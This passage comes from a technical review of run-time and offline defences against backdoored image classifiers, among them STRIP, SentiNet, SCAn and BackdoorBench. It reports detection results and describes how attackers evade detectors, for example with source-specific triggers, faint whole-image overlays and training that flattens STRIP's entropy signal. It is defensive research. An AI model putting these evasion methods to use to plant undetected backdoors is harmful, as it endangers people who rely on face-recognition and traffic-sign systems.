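Gao and colleagues may have reached their explanation because they describe the second measurement differently. They say SentiNet checks the network's confidence on the images with the suspicious region pasted in, whereas SentiNet's algorithm measures confidence on the images covered with noise. Without the noise test, a large trigger could escape detection only by fooling few images.

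Their mechanism could still operate when the region contains only part of the trigger. A cartoon blended over a whole face overlaps with the features that identify the person. Subtracting the region for that person's label would also remove some of the cartoon, and the remaining piece might be too small to set off the trojan. Keeping the untrimmed region as a candidate reduces this risk, but Grad-CAM's 15% threshold can also cut off parts of the trigger. Chou and colleagues did not test such an overlay.

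Transparency may also work partly by making the patch fool the model on fewer clean images. Noise replaces everything in the region, so the patch's transparency has no direct effect on the noise test. A more transparent patch can lower the input's position only by fooling the model on fewer clean images or by changing the region that Grad-CAM selects. Both explanations may therefore be partly right for large, faint triggers, because size lowers the confidence and transparency may lower the number of images on which the model is fooled.

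The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says that SentiNet assumes a small, local trigger with recognisable edges, so that a segmentation algorithm can cut it out. SentiNet does assume a small, local trigger, but the edges probably matter less, because selective search only proposes alternative labels and Grad-CAM finds the suspicious region without following edges.

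Chou and colleagues regard the size limit as unavoidable. Brown and colleagues had observed that a large enough picture of a real toaster would have the same effect as their patch, and Chou and colleagues question whether that counts as an attack. The argument is convincing for a patch that depicts the target class, since a person would also see a toaster, but it doesn't justify missing a trojan. Sunglasses don't make one person look like another to a human observer, and a faint cartoon leaves the original face easy to recognise.

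### Attackers who know about SentiNet

Most of the tests against informed attackers used adversarial patches on a clean network. Attackers who could change only the patch failed to move the Grad-CAM heatmap to another part of the image. They could hide the patch from Grad-CAM, but this weakened it, and patches designed both to hide and to fool the network succeeded at most 10% of the time. An attacker using several patches aimed at different labels could get one past a single check, so the defender has to repeat the check for each additional patch. Replacing the random noise with a checkerboard hardly changed the results on faces, which suggests the defender can keep the choice of pattern secret.

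However, an attacker who could alter every pixel reproduced a chosen heatmap almost exactly. Chou and colleagues exclude this case because they assume a localised attack, but a whole-image trigger gives the attacker that kind of control. In this test, they did not check whether one pattern could mislead Grad-CAM on many different images.

A trojan attacker may also control the training, which tests on a clean network don't cover. Doan and colleagues trained trojaned traffic-sign networks with a penalty on the heat that Grad-CAM assigns to triggered images. A weak penalty had little or no effect on their defence, which, like SentiNet, relies on Grad-CAM. A strong penalty reduced the network's accuracy and the attack success rate. It also lowered average confidence to below 20%, which a defender could notice.

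### Removing the region instead of testing it

Doan and colleagues' method, Februus, also uses Grad-CAM but has no noise test. It cuts the most influential region out of every incoming image, fills the gap with a generative network trained on unlabelled clean images, and classifies the result. Ordinary images lose a region too, but the network usually repaints it well enough to preserve the label. A car can therefore still act on a sign after its image has been repainted, whereas SentiNet would only raise an alarm.

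Februus repaints the region it removes, which avoids the problem that a large region looks ordinary, but a large gap is harder to repaint. On German traffic signs with a Post-it note as the trigger, Februus reduced the attack success rate to 1.93% when the note covered 25% of the image, and to zero for smaller notes. Accuracy on the repainted signs began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image, and it was 80.61% at 25%, compared with about 97% for the network on clean signs. Large triggers therefore mainly lower accuracy rather than let attacks through. If a trigger were blended over the whole image and Februus removed the entire affected area, it would have nothing left from which to repaint the original.

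Februus also offers some protection against source-specific triggers, because it does not need the trigger to work on other images. Doan and colleagues trained a face recogniser whose trigger worked mainly on 50 selected people out of 170. Februus lowered the attack success rate on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, locate the trigger with access only to the classifier's output. Their method, TRIM, divides the image with a general-purpose segmentation model, repaints one segment at a time and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM marks the segment as suspicious, and at the end it repaints all the marked segments together. The method needs no clean samples. Repainting a segment takes 5.87 seconds with an image-generating model but about 0.02 seconds with a simple algorithm that copies colours from the surrounding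 pixels.

TRIM ignores any segment larger than 25% of the image, because removing the main object from a clean photograph would change its label. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed this limit, 8.5% of attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded, compared with 2.0% at a limit of 30%. TRIM would not inspect an opaque trigger that forms a single segment above the limit.

The published results don't test that case. TRIM cut the success rate of a patch attack from 98.99% to 0.55%. The paper calls the triggers in that attack larger, but they measured 7 × 7 pixels, which is less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image at its original size. TRIM also cut a blended trigger's success rate from 100% to 6.13%. The heading of those results lists a trigger size of 3 × 3 pixels, so the blended trigger was probably a faint patch rather than a picture laid over the whole image.

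## STRIP: measuring entropy at run time

STRIP blends the whole incoming image with a series of clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. Unlike SentiNet, it does not have to locate the trigger.

### Blending the input with clean images

Gao and colleagues realised that an input-agnostic trigger can be detected because it works regardless of what else is in the image. If the defender lays another picture over an image containing the trigger, the label should stay the same. The label of a clean image should often change, because the second picture interferes with the features the network relies on.

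The STRIP paper gives the example of a trojaned digit recogniser that classifies any digit as a seven when a small square appears in the bottom-right corner. Blending a clean eight separately with a five, a three, a zero and a seven produced varying labels. With the square stamped on the same eight, the network classified all four blends as sevens. Each of three trojaned digits was also blended with 1,000 random ones, and the label never changed.

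To check an incoming image, the defender blends it with each of N randomly chosen held-out clean images and runs the network on all N blends. The defender reads only the class probabilities and doesn't need the correct labels of the held-out images. STRIP therefore works on a model on someone else's server, as long as the server returns probabilities and not just a label.

### Turning the predictions into one number

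STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its Shannon entropy, in bits:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the probability of the first class, p₂ that of the second, and so on. The entropy is zero when the network is certain. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when all ten are equally likely.

Suppose STRIP blends the clean eight with a five, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "five", 0.25 to "eight" and 0.25 to "three". The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the eight carries the trigger, the network might assign 0.99 to "seven" and 0.01 to "eight". The entropy is then 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. STRIP averages the entropies of all N blends and flags the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

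This average measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. The two usually go together, because predictions for a mixture of two objects tend to be uncertain. But suppose the network classified the four blends of the clean eight as a five, a three, a zero and a seven, each with probability 1. Every entropy would be zero, and STRIP would raise a false alarm even though the label changed every time. Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy would avoid this, because each of the four digits would then have a probability of 0.25, for an entropy of 2 bits.

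This may be one reason STRIP found handwritten digits the hardest of its three datasets. Clean digits had an average entropy of 0.19 to 0.20 bits, about the entropy of a single prediction split 97% to 3%. Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged around 1 bit.

### Setting the threshold without trojaned images

The defender has no trojaned images to measure, so STRIP sets the entropy threshold from clean images alone. The defender computes the entropy of a set of held-out clean images and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, then chooses an acceptable false rejection rate and sets the threshold so that this share of the distribution lies below it. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

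On one of the trojaned CIFAR-10 models, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. This gives a threshold of

0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27

which is close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues report.

The normal distribution fits less well near zero, because entropy can't be negative. For the digit model with the square trigger, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. A normal distribution with these values puts about 0.4% of clean images below zero, so the method can't set a usable threshold for an FRR lower than that. A defender with 2,000 clean images could avoid assuming a normal distribution by ranking the images by entropy and using the 20th-lowest value as the threshold for a 1% FRR.

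### Results on digits, objects and road signs

The main tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 trojaned images for each model, with N = 100. The table gives the share of trojaned images that STRIP missed at three preset false rejection rates.

| Dataset | Trigger | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square of 9 pixels, 1.15% of the image | 1.1% | 1.85% | not given |
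| MNIST | Heart, resized to the full image | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At an FRR of 1%, STRIP missed 37 of the 2,000 digits with the square, a FAR of 1.85%. Gao and colleagues write that an FRR of 1% always keeps the FAR below 1%, but in their results this is true only of the average. Their comparison of the four defences gives an overall FAR of 0.46%, which appears to be 1.85% divided by four. They tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, and dividing by five would give 0.37%.

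The smallest trigger in the table was the hardest to detect, but the network is a more likely cause than the trigger's size. The first digit recogniser had only two convolutional layers. When the researchers repeated the test with the same square and an eight-layer network, the FAR fell to 0% at an FRR of 1% and to 0.03% at an FRR of 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 with the large trigger, a shallow network missed 0.6% of trojaned images at an FRR of 1%, while a deeper one missed none. The researchers suggest that a network with more parameters memorises the trigger more firmly and is also more sensitive to blending on clean images. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed on most deep networks, though the deepest network in the STRIP tests had only 20 layers.

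Some of the missed images were harmless. The researchers examined ten trojaned images that had passed the check on the shallow CIFAR-10 network, which assigned only four of them to the attacker's target. In the other six, the trigger was too weak to work, for example because it hardly stood out against the picture. All ten count as failures in the FAR, so it overstates the danger somewhat.

### A cartoon over the whole image

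To test a whole-image trigger, Gao and colleagues blended the Hello Kitty picture over entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency. The trojaned network classified 86% of clean images correctly, about as many as a clean network, and assigned 99.98% of triggered images to the target label. The highest entropy of any trojaned image was 0.0024, and the lowest of any clean image was 0.0035. A threshold between these values separates all the trojaned images from the clean ones, so the researchers report an FAR and an FRR of 0%.

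The gap is only 0.0011 bits wide, and its upper edge depends on a single clean image. With the large trigger on the same dataset, the lowest clean entropy was 0.092 and the highest trojaned entropy was 0.005. The cartoon's trojaned images therefore had lower entropies than those with the large trigger, and the gap was narrow because at least one clean image was almost as stable under blending as the trojaned ones. Another batch of clean images could easily include one below 0.0024, which would make perfect separation impossible.

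A defender would not normally set the threshold inside this gap. At an FRR of 1%, the thresholds for the two other CIFAR-10 models were 0.28 and 0.38, more than a hundred times the highest entropy of any image with the cartoon. The researchers do not give the mean and standard deviation for the cartoon model, but if its clean entropies were similarly distributed, STRIP would catch all the trojaned images with a false alarm rate of about 1%. It is therefore more certain that STRIP detects this trigger than that it does so without errors.

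Predictions for some clean images stay stable because their subject is very easy to recognise. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that networks confidently recognise objects with a standard shape and colour, such as stop signs, against almost any background. The paper calls these "natural backdoor objects". A traffic-sign system handles many of them, so its defender should expect false alarms to cluster on certain classes.

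### What blending depends on

The stamping formula shows why the size of the trigger has no direct effect on STRIP. Let w be the weight of the incoming image in the blend and 1 − w the weight of the clean one. Each pixel of a blended trojaned image is

w × [(1 − m) × old pixel + m × pattern] + (1 − w) × clean pixel

The trigger has strength w × m at every pixel it covers, regardless of its size. With equal weights, an opaque sticker has a strength of 0.5, and the Hello Kitty overlay at 70% transparency has 0.15. Size does affect Neural Cleanse, which adds up m over all pixels, and SentiNet, which covers more of each clean image as the suspicious region grows.

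STRIP depends instead on whether the network still responds to the weakened trigger among the features of two other pictures. According to *TED++* (2025), the method relies heavily on the assumption that triggers dominate predictions. It also needs the trigger to work on inputs of every class, so it can miss a source-specific trigger. A larger trigger may even make detection easier, because more pixels carry the pattern, but only if the network has learned to respond strongly to it.

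Gao and colleagues tested faint triggers separately, using the small trigger on CIFAR-10 at an FRR of 0.5%.

| Transparency | Attack success rate | Lowest clean entropy | Highest trojaned entropy | Threshold | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.0647 | 0.6218 | 0.2247 | 0.10% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.0040 | 0.0172 | 0.1526 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.0323 | 0.0167 | 0.1546 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 0.0314 | below 0.0001 | 0.1459 | 0% |
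| 50% | 100% | 0.0235 | below 0.0001 | 0.1001 | 0% |

STRIP missed one trojaned image in a thousand at 90% transparency, when the trigger was almost invisible, and none in the other tests. At 80%, some trojaned images had higher entropies than the clean image with the lowest entropy, but all were well below the threshold. The researchers varied transparency only for a small trigger, and the cartoon test used one transparency. They did not test whole-image triggers that were more than 70% transparent, though later studies often use 80%.

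### The cost of N extra predictions

STRIP is much faster than SentiNet. Gao and colleagues timed it on a 20-layer traffic-sign network with N = 10. Creating the ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, so the whole check took 6.125 milliseconds, 1.32 times as long as an ordinary prediction (4.63 milliseconds). Running the prediction and the check one after the other would take 10.755 milliseconds. A system with spare hardware can run them at the same time, and can also divide the blends among several copies of the model.

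With N = 10, STRIP still separated clean and trojaned traffic signs perfectly. The other accuracy tests used N = 100, which would take about 60 milliseconds if the time grows in proportion. Doan and colleagues consider about 100 milliseconds acceptable for self-driving cars, so STRIP would fit within that limit but leave little time for anything else.

The defender can choose N without any trojaned images. When N is small, an image's average entropy depends heavily on which clean images the defender draws to blend with it. The standard deviation of this average across clean inputs therefore falls as N grows, then levels off once most of the remaining variation comes from the inputs themselves. Gao and colleagues suggest using the N at which it levels off, which was about ten for the traffic-sign model.

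### Many triggers, and attackers who expect the check

Other triggers in the same model should make little difference to STRIP, because it compares each incoming image with clean images rather than comparing labels with one another, as Neural Cleanse does. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 network, one for each label, and all ten worked every time. STRIP made no errors for most labels. In the worst case, "airplane", it missed 0.1% of trojaned images at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. It also made no errors on a network with ten triggers that all led to the same label.

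An attacker who controls the training can manipulate the entropy that STRIP measures by making the network's predictions vary as much on blended trojaned images as on blended clean ones. When STRIP's researchers tested such an attack, the two sets of entropies looked alike, so a threshold could no longer separate them. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, and accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, hardly lower than before.

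Gao and colleagues reply that the attack can be detected another way. Clean images on the manipulated network always had an entropy above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, and their entropies no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who runs held-out images through STRIP before deployment would notice that something was wrong. The same abnormal pattern appeared on traffic signs.

This reply turns STRIP into an offline check. The defender learns that the model is suspicious but can't tell which inputs carry a trigger. The defender also needs to know roughly what entropies are normal, and these vary from about 0.2 to 1.1 bits across the paper's models. An average above 3 bits stands out on any ten-class model, but the researchers tested only one version of the attack, and a subtler one might raise the clean entropies less.

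### Detectors that need only a label

Two detectors from 2023 work even with a service that returns no probabilities. Both alter the incoming image step by step and record when the predicted label changes.

SCALE-UP (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at 255. A pixel with brightness 40 becomes 120, then 200, and then stays at 255. The score is the share of these five copies that keep the original label, so if four of them do, the score is 0.8. Trojaned images tend to keep their label while clean ones lose it. *SCALE-UP* proves, for a simplified model of a network, that this must happen as the number of poisoned training samples approaches the number of clean ones, which is far more poisoned samples than a real attack needs.

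The check needs no clean images, though a few from each class improve it slightly because some classes are naturally more stable than others. In tests, classifying the copies as one batch slowed the network by about 5%. One weakness, which *TED++* also points out, is that pixels soon reach maximum brightness.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which applies 15 common kinds of image damage, such as noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. A clean image's label usually changes at similar levels across the different kinds, while a trigger may survive every level of one kind and fail at the lowest level of another. The score is the standard deviation of the recorded levels. With five kinds of damage, a clean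 image with levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 would score 0.5, and a trojaned one with levels 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6 would score 2.2.

TeCo needs no clean images either, but without them the defender has to guess a threshold. With a threshold of 1 everywhere, it classified about 79% of images correctly on average. It also requires up to 75 extra predictions per input, compared with five for SCALE-UP.

### Results on whole-image triggers

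Liu and colleagues compared TeCo with STRIP and FreqDetector. FreqDetector never queries the model. It is a separate network trained on clean images and altered copies to spot unnatural frequencies, which are patterns of fine or coarse detail that photographs rarely contain. The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random trojaned image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows the lowest and highest values across their datasets and networks.

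| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | FreqDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.736–0.992 | 0.682–0.987 | 0.526–0.989 |
| Picture blended over the image | 0.533–0.959 | 0.917–0.982 | 0.961–0.999 |
| Smooth pattern over the image | 0.912–0.995 | 0.834–0.993 | 0.834–0.964 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.356–0.726 | 0.888–0.987 | 0.426–0.655 |

STRIP did better on the smooth pattern than on the patch in all eight combinations of dataset and network where the researchers tested both, which is good evidence that covering the whole image does not in itself defeat STRIP. But its results on blended pictures were uneven. The two lowest values, 0.726 and 0.533, came from CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Gao and colleagues had reported no errors with Hello Kitty.

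Differences in set-up probably explain part of this disagreement. STRIP scored only 0.790 and 0.736 on patches in the same two CIFAR-10 networks, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 0.989 for a patch on that dataset. Liu and colleagues also found that STRIP's performance depends on the network design. Yet *NCCR* (2025) reports a similar weakness on CIFAR-10 in a test where STRIP scored 0.99 on patches. In that test, STRIP scored 0.74 on blended pictures, 0.68 on simulated reflections and 0.65 on a wave pattern laid over the image. Activation clustering scored at least 0.98 on all four trigger types.

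The difference may come from how well each pattern survives blending. A smooth pattern changes large areas in the same direction, which a second photograph doesn't easily hide. The outlines of a faint cartoon can get lost among those of two other pictures. This explanation is untested, but it would fit the results for warping, which slightly moves the picture's own outlines and adds no pattern. Blending in an unwarped image hides these small shifts. An AUROC below 0.5 means the trojaned images tended to have higher entropies than the clean ones, so the trigger must often have stopped working in the blends.

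SCALE-UP detects such triggers better than STRIP, though its performance varies by trigger. In tests by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, its AUROC without clean images was 0.918 for warping and 0.945 for a faint pattern that differs from image to image, while STRIP was at chance on both. For a fixed perturbation spread over the whole image, SCALE-UP reached 0.816 and STRIP 0.671. On Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP's AUROC for that perturbation fell to 0.763. For patch triggers, its AUROC stayed above 0.93 at every size the researchers tested.

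Gao and colleagues are right that trigger size does not limit STRIP as it limits SentiNet. However, many whole-image triggers are faint or change the picture in ways that blending destroys, and STRIP often misses those. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) similarly describes STRIP as a way to catch visible patches and warns that defences confined to the input will miss sufficiently subtle triggers.

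Attackers can also train a model to evade the label-only detectors. An attack designed against SCALE-UP lowered the detector's AUROC for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, but mild random noise then disabled the trigger. Liu and colleagues found that training a model to evade TeCo usually reduced its accuracy or the attack's success rate, except when the trigger differed for each image. With that trigger, TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell by only about three percentage points. On two other datasets, TeCo's AUROC stayed at 0.91.

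### Run-time defences from 2025 and 2026

TRACE, by Zhang and colleagues, extends STRIP's idea to object detectors. It blends the incoming picture with varied backgrounds at low strength and measures how much the confidence in each detected object changes. In their example, the confidence in an object produced by a trigger had a variance of only 0.008 over 50 backgrounds. To avoid flagging real objects whose confidence is also stable, such as stop signs, TRACE compares each stable object with reference pictures of its class. It also pastes extra objects into the scene, because some triggers make real objects disappear and leave no stable detection to measure. The method needs publicly available pictures but no training data.

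*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes no extra queries to the model, because a customer pays for each one. It cleans every image before sending it. It first repaints opaque patches, then removes overlays, and finally adds a little noise and removes it to destroy fainter triggers. To remove an overlay, a network treats the ordinary picture as noise, reconstructs the pattern on top of it, and subtracts that pattern.

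BDFirewall is one of the few recent run-time defences tested on the Hello Kitty trigger itself. At 80% transparency on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate from 99.92% to 4.01%, and the model then classified 74.69% of the cleaned images correctly. On larger photographs, the success rate fell from 98.78% to 7.93%. Because BDFirewall alters every input, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images also dropped, from 93.47% to 88.52%. STRIP leaves accepted images unchanged, so it affects clean inputs only by wrongly rejecting about 1% of them. BDFirewall also needs a small clean dataset that resembles the model's task, and Li and colleagues found that it removed overlays less reliably when that dataset matched the task poorly.

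TRIM, the region-by-region method of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, is poorly suited to triggers that cover the whole image, because it skips large regions. Its weakest published result is on triggers that differ from image to image, where 16.34% of attacks still succeeded. TRIM gets faster with use because it stores the regions it has already examined. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it repainted and tested only about 10% of new regions.

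The label-only detectors look less reliable on vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into small squares and learns which to give the most weight. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both detectors against attackers who had optimised a patch for such networks. Across three attacks, SCALE-UP's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.81 and TeCo's between 0.51 and 0.89. Neither could run on an image-captioning model, which has no fixed set of labels to compare.

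The same study offers a reason why overlays behave differently from patches. Transformers have several "attention heads", which normally focus on different parts of the image. A patch makes nearly all of them focus on one spot. A faint overlay works through the combined effect of many squares and influences some heads more than others, so blending may disrupt its effect on the prediction more easily. DetectViT checks for both patterns. It adds almost no computing time because the network has already calculated the attention values, but reading them requires internal access. On one patch attack, it detected every trojaned image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones.

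## Independent tests of the four defences

A trigger that works only on images of certain classes can defeat all four defences without being large. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested activation clustering, Neural Cleanse, SentiNet and STRIP against these source-specific triggers. No other independent study seems to have tested all four.

An ordinary trigger dominates the network's decision. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues added 200 triggered images from a single class to the GTSRB traffic-sign data, about 0.5% of the total. The network then gave the target label to 54.6% of triggered test images from all classes, although it had seen the trigger on only one class in training. When the trigger was added to random pictures that belonged to no class, the network gave them the target label 98.7% of the time. It had learned to link the trigger to the label in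 a way that hardly depends on the rest of the picture, and all four defences look for signs of this.

With a source-specific trigger, the network responds to the trigger combined with features of a chosen class, and the trigger has little effect on images from other classes. For example, a face recogniser might identify one corrupt administrator as the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but still correctly recognise everyone else who wears it. When Tang and colleagues contaminated 2.1% of the traffic-sign data, the network assigned the target label to 97.0% of source-class images with the trigger, but only 12.1% of images from other classes with the trigger. At 3% contamination, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%. Accuracy on clean signs stayed at about 96%, the same as for an untampered network.

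### Results on traffic signs and CIFAR-10

To test the two offline defences, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with source-specific trojans on GTSRB, using 32 triggers for each of the 43 possible target labels, and another 320 on CIFAR-10. They tested SentiNet and STRIP on 4,000 images, half of them trojaned. The table shows how many clean cases each defence flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the trojaned ones. A case is a class for the offline defences and a single image for SentiNet and STRIP.

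| Defence | GTSRB, ordinary trigger | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing, which would flag 95% of innocent cases in order to catch 95% of the trojaned ones. At its usual threshold, it flagged 89 of the 1,376 target labels (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 innocent labels (5.4%). Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern that moves images of every class to the same label, but a source-specific trigger is meant to work only on images from certain classes. In a further test on five networks, the target label's norm fell into the lowest quarter only once the trigger worked on about half of all images, and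 reaching the lowest quarter is a weaker standard than an anomaly index of 2.

SentiNet failed even though Tang and colleagues assumed that it had located the trigger exactly. Its pasting test detects a trigger only if the trigger works on most clean images. If those images come evenly from 43 classes, only about 2 in 100 belong to the source class, which is the class the trigger is meant to work on.

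STRIP has the same problem with the images it blends in, which helps explain why it did better with ten classes than with 43. Tang and colleagues then blended each input only with images from the source class, an advantage no real defender would have. False alarms fell to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 but were still 54.2% on traffic signs. This kind of trojan needs both the trigger and the features of the source class, and blending weakens both.

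The result for activation clustering is less certain. Tang and colleagues wrote their own version and judged each class by its silhouette score instead of retraining without the suspect cluster, the test that the method's inventors trusted most. They also used a lot of poison on the traffic-sign dataset, GTSRB. Its classes average 912 training images, so 800 poisoned ones would make up 47% of a typical target class, and the rule based on cluster size would probably have failed too.

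Activation clustering did detect the same attack in a later test on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, ran it on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with 5% poison. It caught every poisoned sample and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the later test used a deeper network and more poison, and counted samples where Tang and colleagues had counted classes. But the later result shows that source-specific poison doesn't always escape activation clustering.

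### Do the inventors' own answers solve the problem?

Neural Cleanse anticipated source-specific triggers and proposed a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, using clean images of the source class alone. This worked on a digit recogniser with one such trojan, but it requires many searches. GTSRB has 43 × 42, or 1,806, ordered pairs. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for an ordinary scan, searching them all would take a little over six hours, which is tolerable. For the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, it would take about 278 days at 14.6 seconds per search.

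Wang and colleagues suggested a divide-and-conquer scheme to reduce the number of searches to roughly N log₂ N for N labels, or about 230 for GTSRB. Tang and colleagues argue that this can't work because the search rarely detects the trojan when it runs on images of many classes together, and their 6.5% detection rate supports this.

Pairwise searching would probably also cause more false alarms, because every pair of naturally similar classes, such as nines and fours, would produce an unusually small norm. One test on ten digits gives little evidence of how often that would happen in a larger model.

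Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a source-specific trigger with seven source classes, a much easier case than a single source class. In a ten-class model with seven sources, about 70 of every 100 blends would include a second picture from a source class, and so would still contain features the trigger depends on. With one source class among 43, about 2 of every 100 would. The test therefore shows little about the narrow triggers that an attacker targeting a particular victim would choose.

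Popovic and colleagues also included triggers with a single source class when they compared DeBackdoor, their query-only search, with existing defences. DeBackdoor did better than Neural Cleanse and STRIP in most settings.

### SCAn: comparing each class with all the others

Tang and colleagues' own defence, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), reads the same activations as activation clustering but judges them by how much samples normally vary. It treats the activations of each sample as a sum:

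activations = identity of the class + variation

In face recognition, the identity is what all photographs of one person share, and the variation comes from pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, so the defender can estimate it from clean images of all classes and apply that estimate to a class that may contain poison.

For each class, SCAn asks whether the samples fit better around one centre or two. It first finds the best division into two groups, then computes

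J = sum over all samples of [(distance to the single centre)² − (distance to the centre of the sample's own group)²]

with distances measured in units of the normal variation. Suppose, in one dimension, that a poisoned class has samples at 1, 1, 5 and 5. The single centre is 3, and each sample lies 2 away from it, so the first terms add up to 16. The two groups have centres at 1 and 5, and each sample lies exactly on its group's centre, so J is 16. For a clean class with samples at 2, 3, 3 and 4, the best division puts one of the outer samples in a group by itself. The squared distances then add up to 2 for one centre and about 0.7 for two, so J is only about 1.3.

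SCAn standardises these values and compares the classes using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does. It flags any class whose final score exceeds e² (about 7.4).

SCAn differs from k-means in how it measures distance. K-means gives every direction the same weight, so a natural difference within a class can outweigh a small amount of poison. SCAn gives less weight to any direction in which all classes vary. With source-specific triggers, at the setting that caught 95% of contaminated classes, it wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean ones on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. So the poisoned activations were separable from the clean ones, although they overlapped when Tang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions.

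SCAn needs more access than any of the four defences except activation clustering. The defender must have the poisoned training data, the network's activations and a set of clean images. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images in the main comparison. In other tests, SCAn worked with clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset, and it still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were contaminated. More trojans require more clean data. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets, and detecting 21 target classes out of 43 required a clean set of 18%.

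SCAn has a run-time version for customers who only download a model. It updates its statistics with each incoming image. Tang and colleagues estimate that it becomes reliable only after about 50 attack images have arrived, which is far too late for a door lock or a car.

SCAn assumes that all classes vary equally, which suits faces and road signs but may fit less well where classes are very mixed. On a large set of faces, people photographed both as babies and as adults scored higher than others, though still well below contaminated classes. SCAn also needs one class to stand out. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it caught none of the poison when the attacker relabelled every class as the next, while activation clustering caught 97.8%.

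Zhang and colleagues confirmed that SCAn works well against Tang and colleagues' own attack, catching every poisoned sample with no false alarms. *SCR* (2026) introduces a newer detector of poisoned samples and still uses SCAn for comparison. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, SCAn caught 96.4% of samples with a blended trigger and flagged no clean ones. FLARE, which gathers unusual activations from every layer, caught 97.8% of those samples but only 7.0% of samples with a patch.

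### Patches, blended pictures and warps in later benchmarks

Benchmarks run many defences on the same networks, which removes some of the differences between individual papers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, combined 12 attacks with 16 defences, five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four network designs and four datasets. One of their measures is

rating = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

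where a rise in either counts as zero. A perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The rating suits defences that clean the data or repair the model. It doesn't suit run-time checks such as STRIP and SentiNet, although the benchmark includes code for both.

At 5% poison on ResNet-18, most defences scored well against patches, and all scored poorly against blended pictures on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues call activation clustering "quite ineffective" on every dataset and advise against using it. The attack also remained stronger after activation clustering when more of the data was poisoned, which would be expected if the method misses a share of the poisoned samples. After Neural Cleanse's repair, the attack success rate often rose with the poisoning rate, then fell at 10%. Wu and colleagues think the likely reason is that the repair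 includes ordinary retraining on clean data. At 10% poison, the trojaned network fitted the clean images less well, so retraining changed it more.

The advice against activation clustering goes too far if patches are the main concern. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, it caught 96.8% of patched samples, close to the 96.0% that Tamang measured at the same rate. But it caught only 2.3% of samples poisoned with a blended picture while flagging 7.7% of clean samples, so it was about three times as likely to flag a clean sample as a poisoned one. The much better scores for activation clustering on blended pictures in *NCCR* came from a deeper, 34-layer network.

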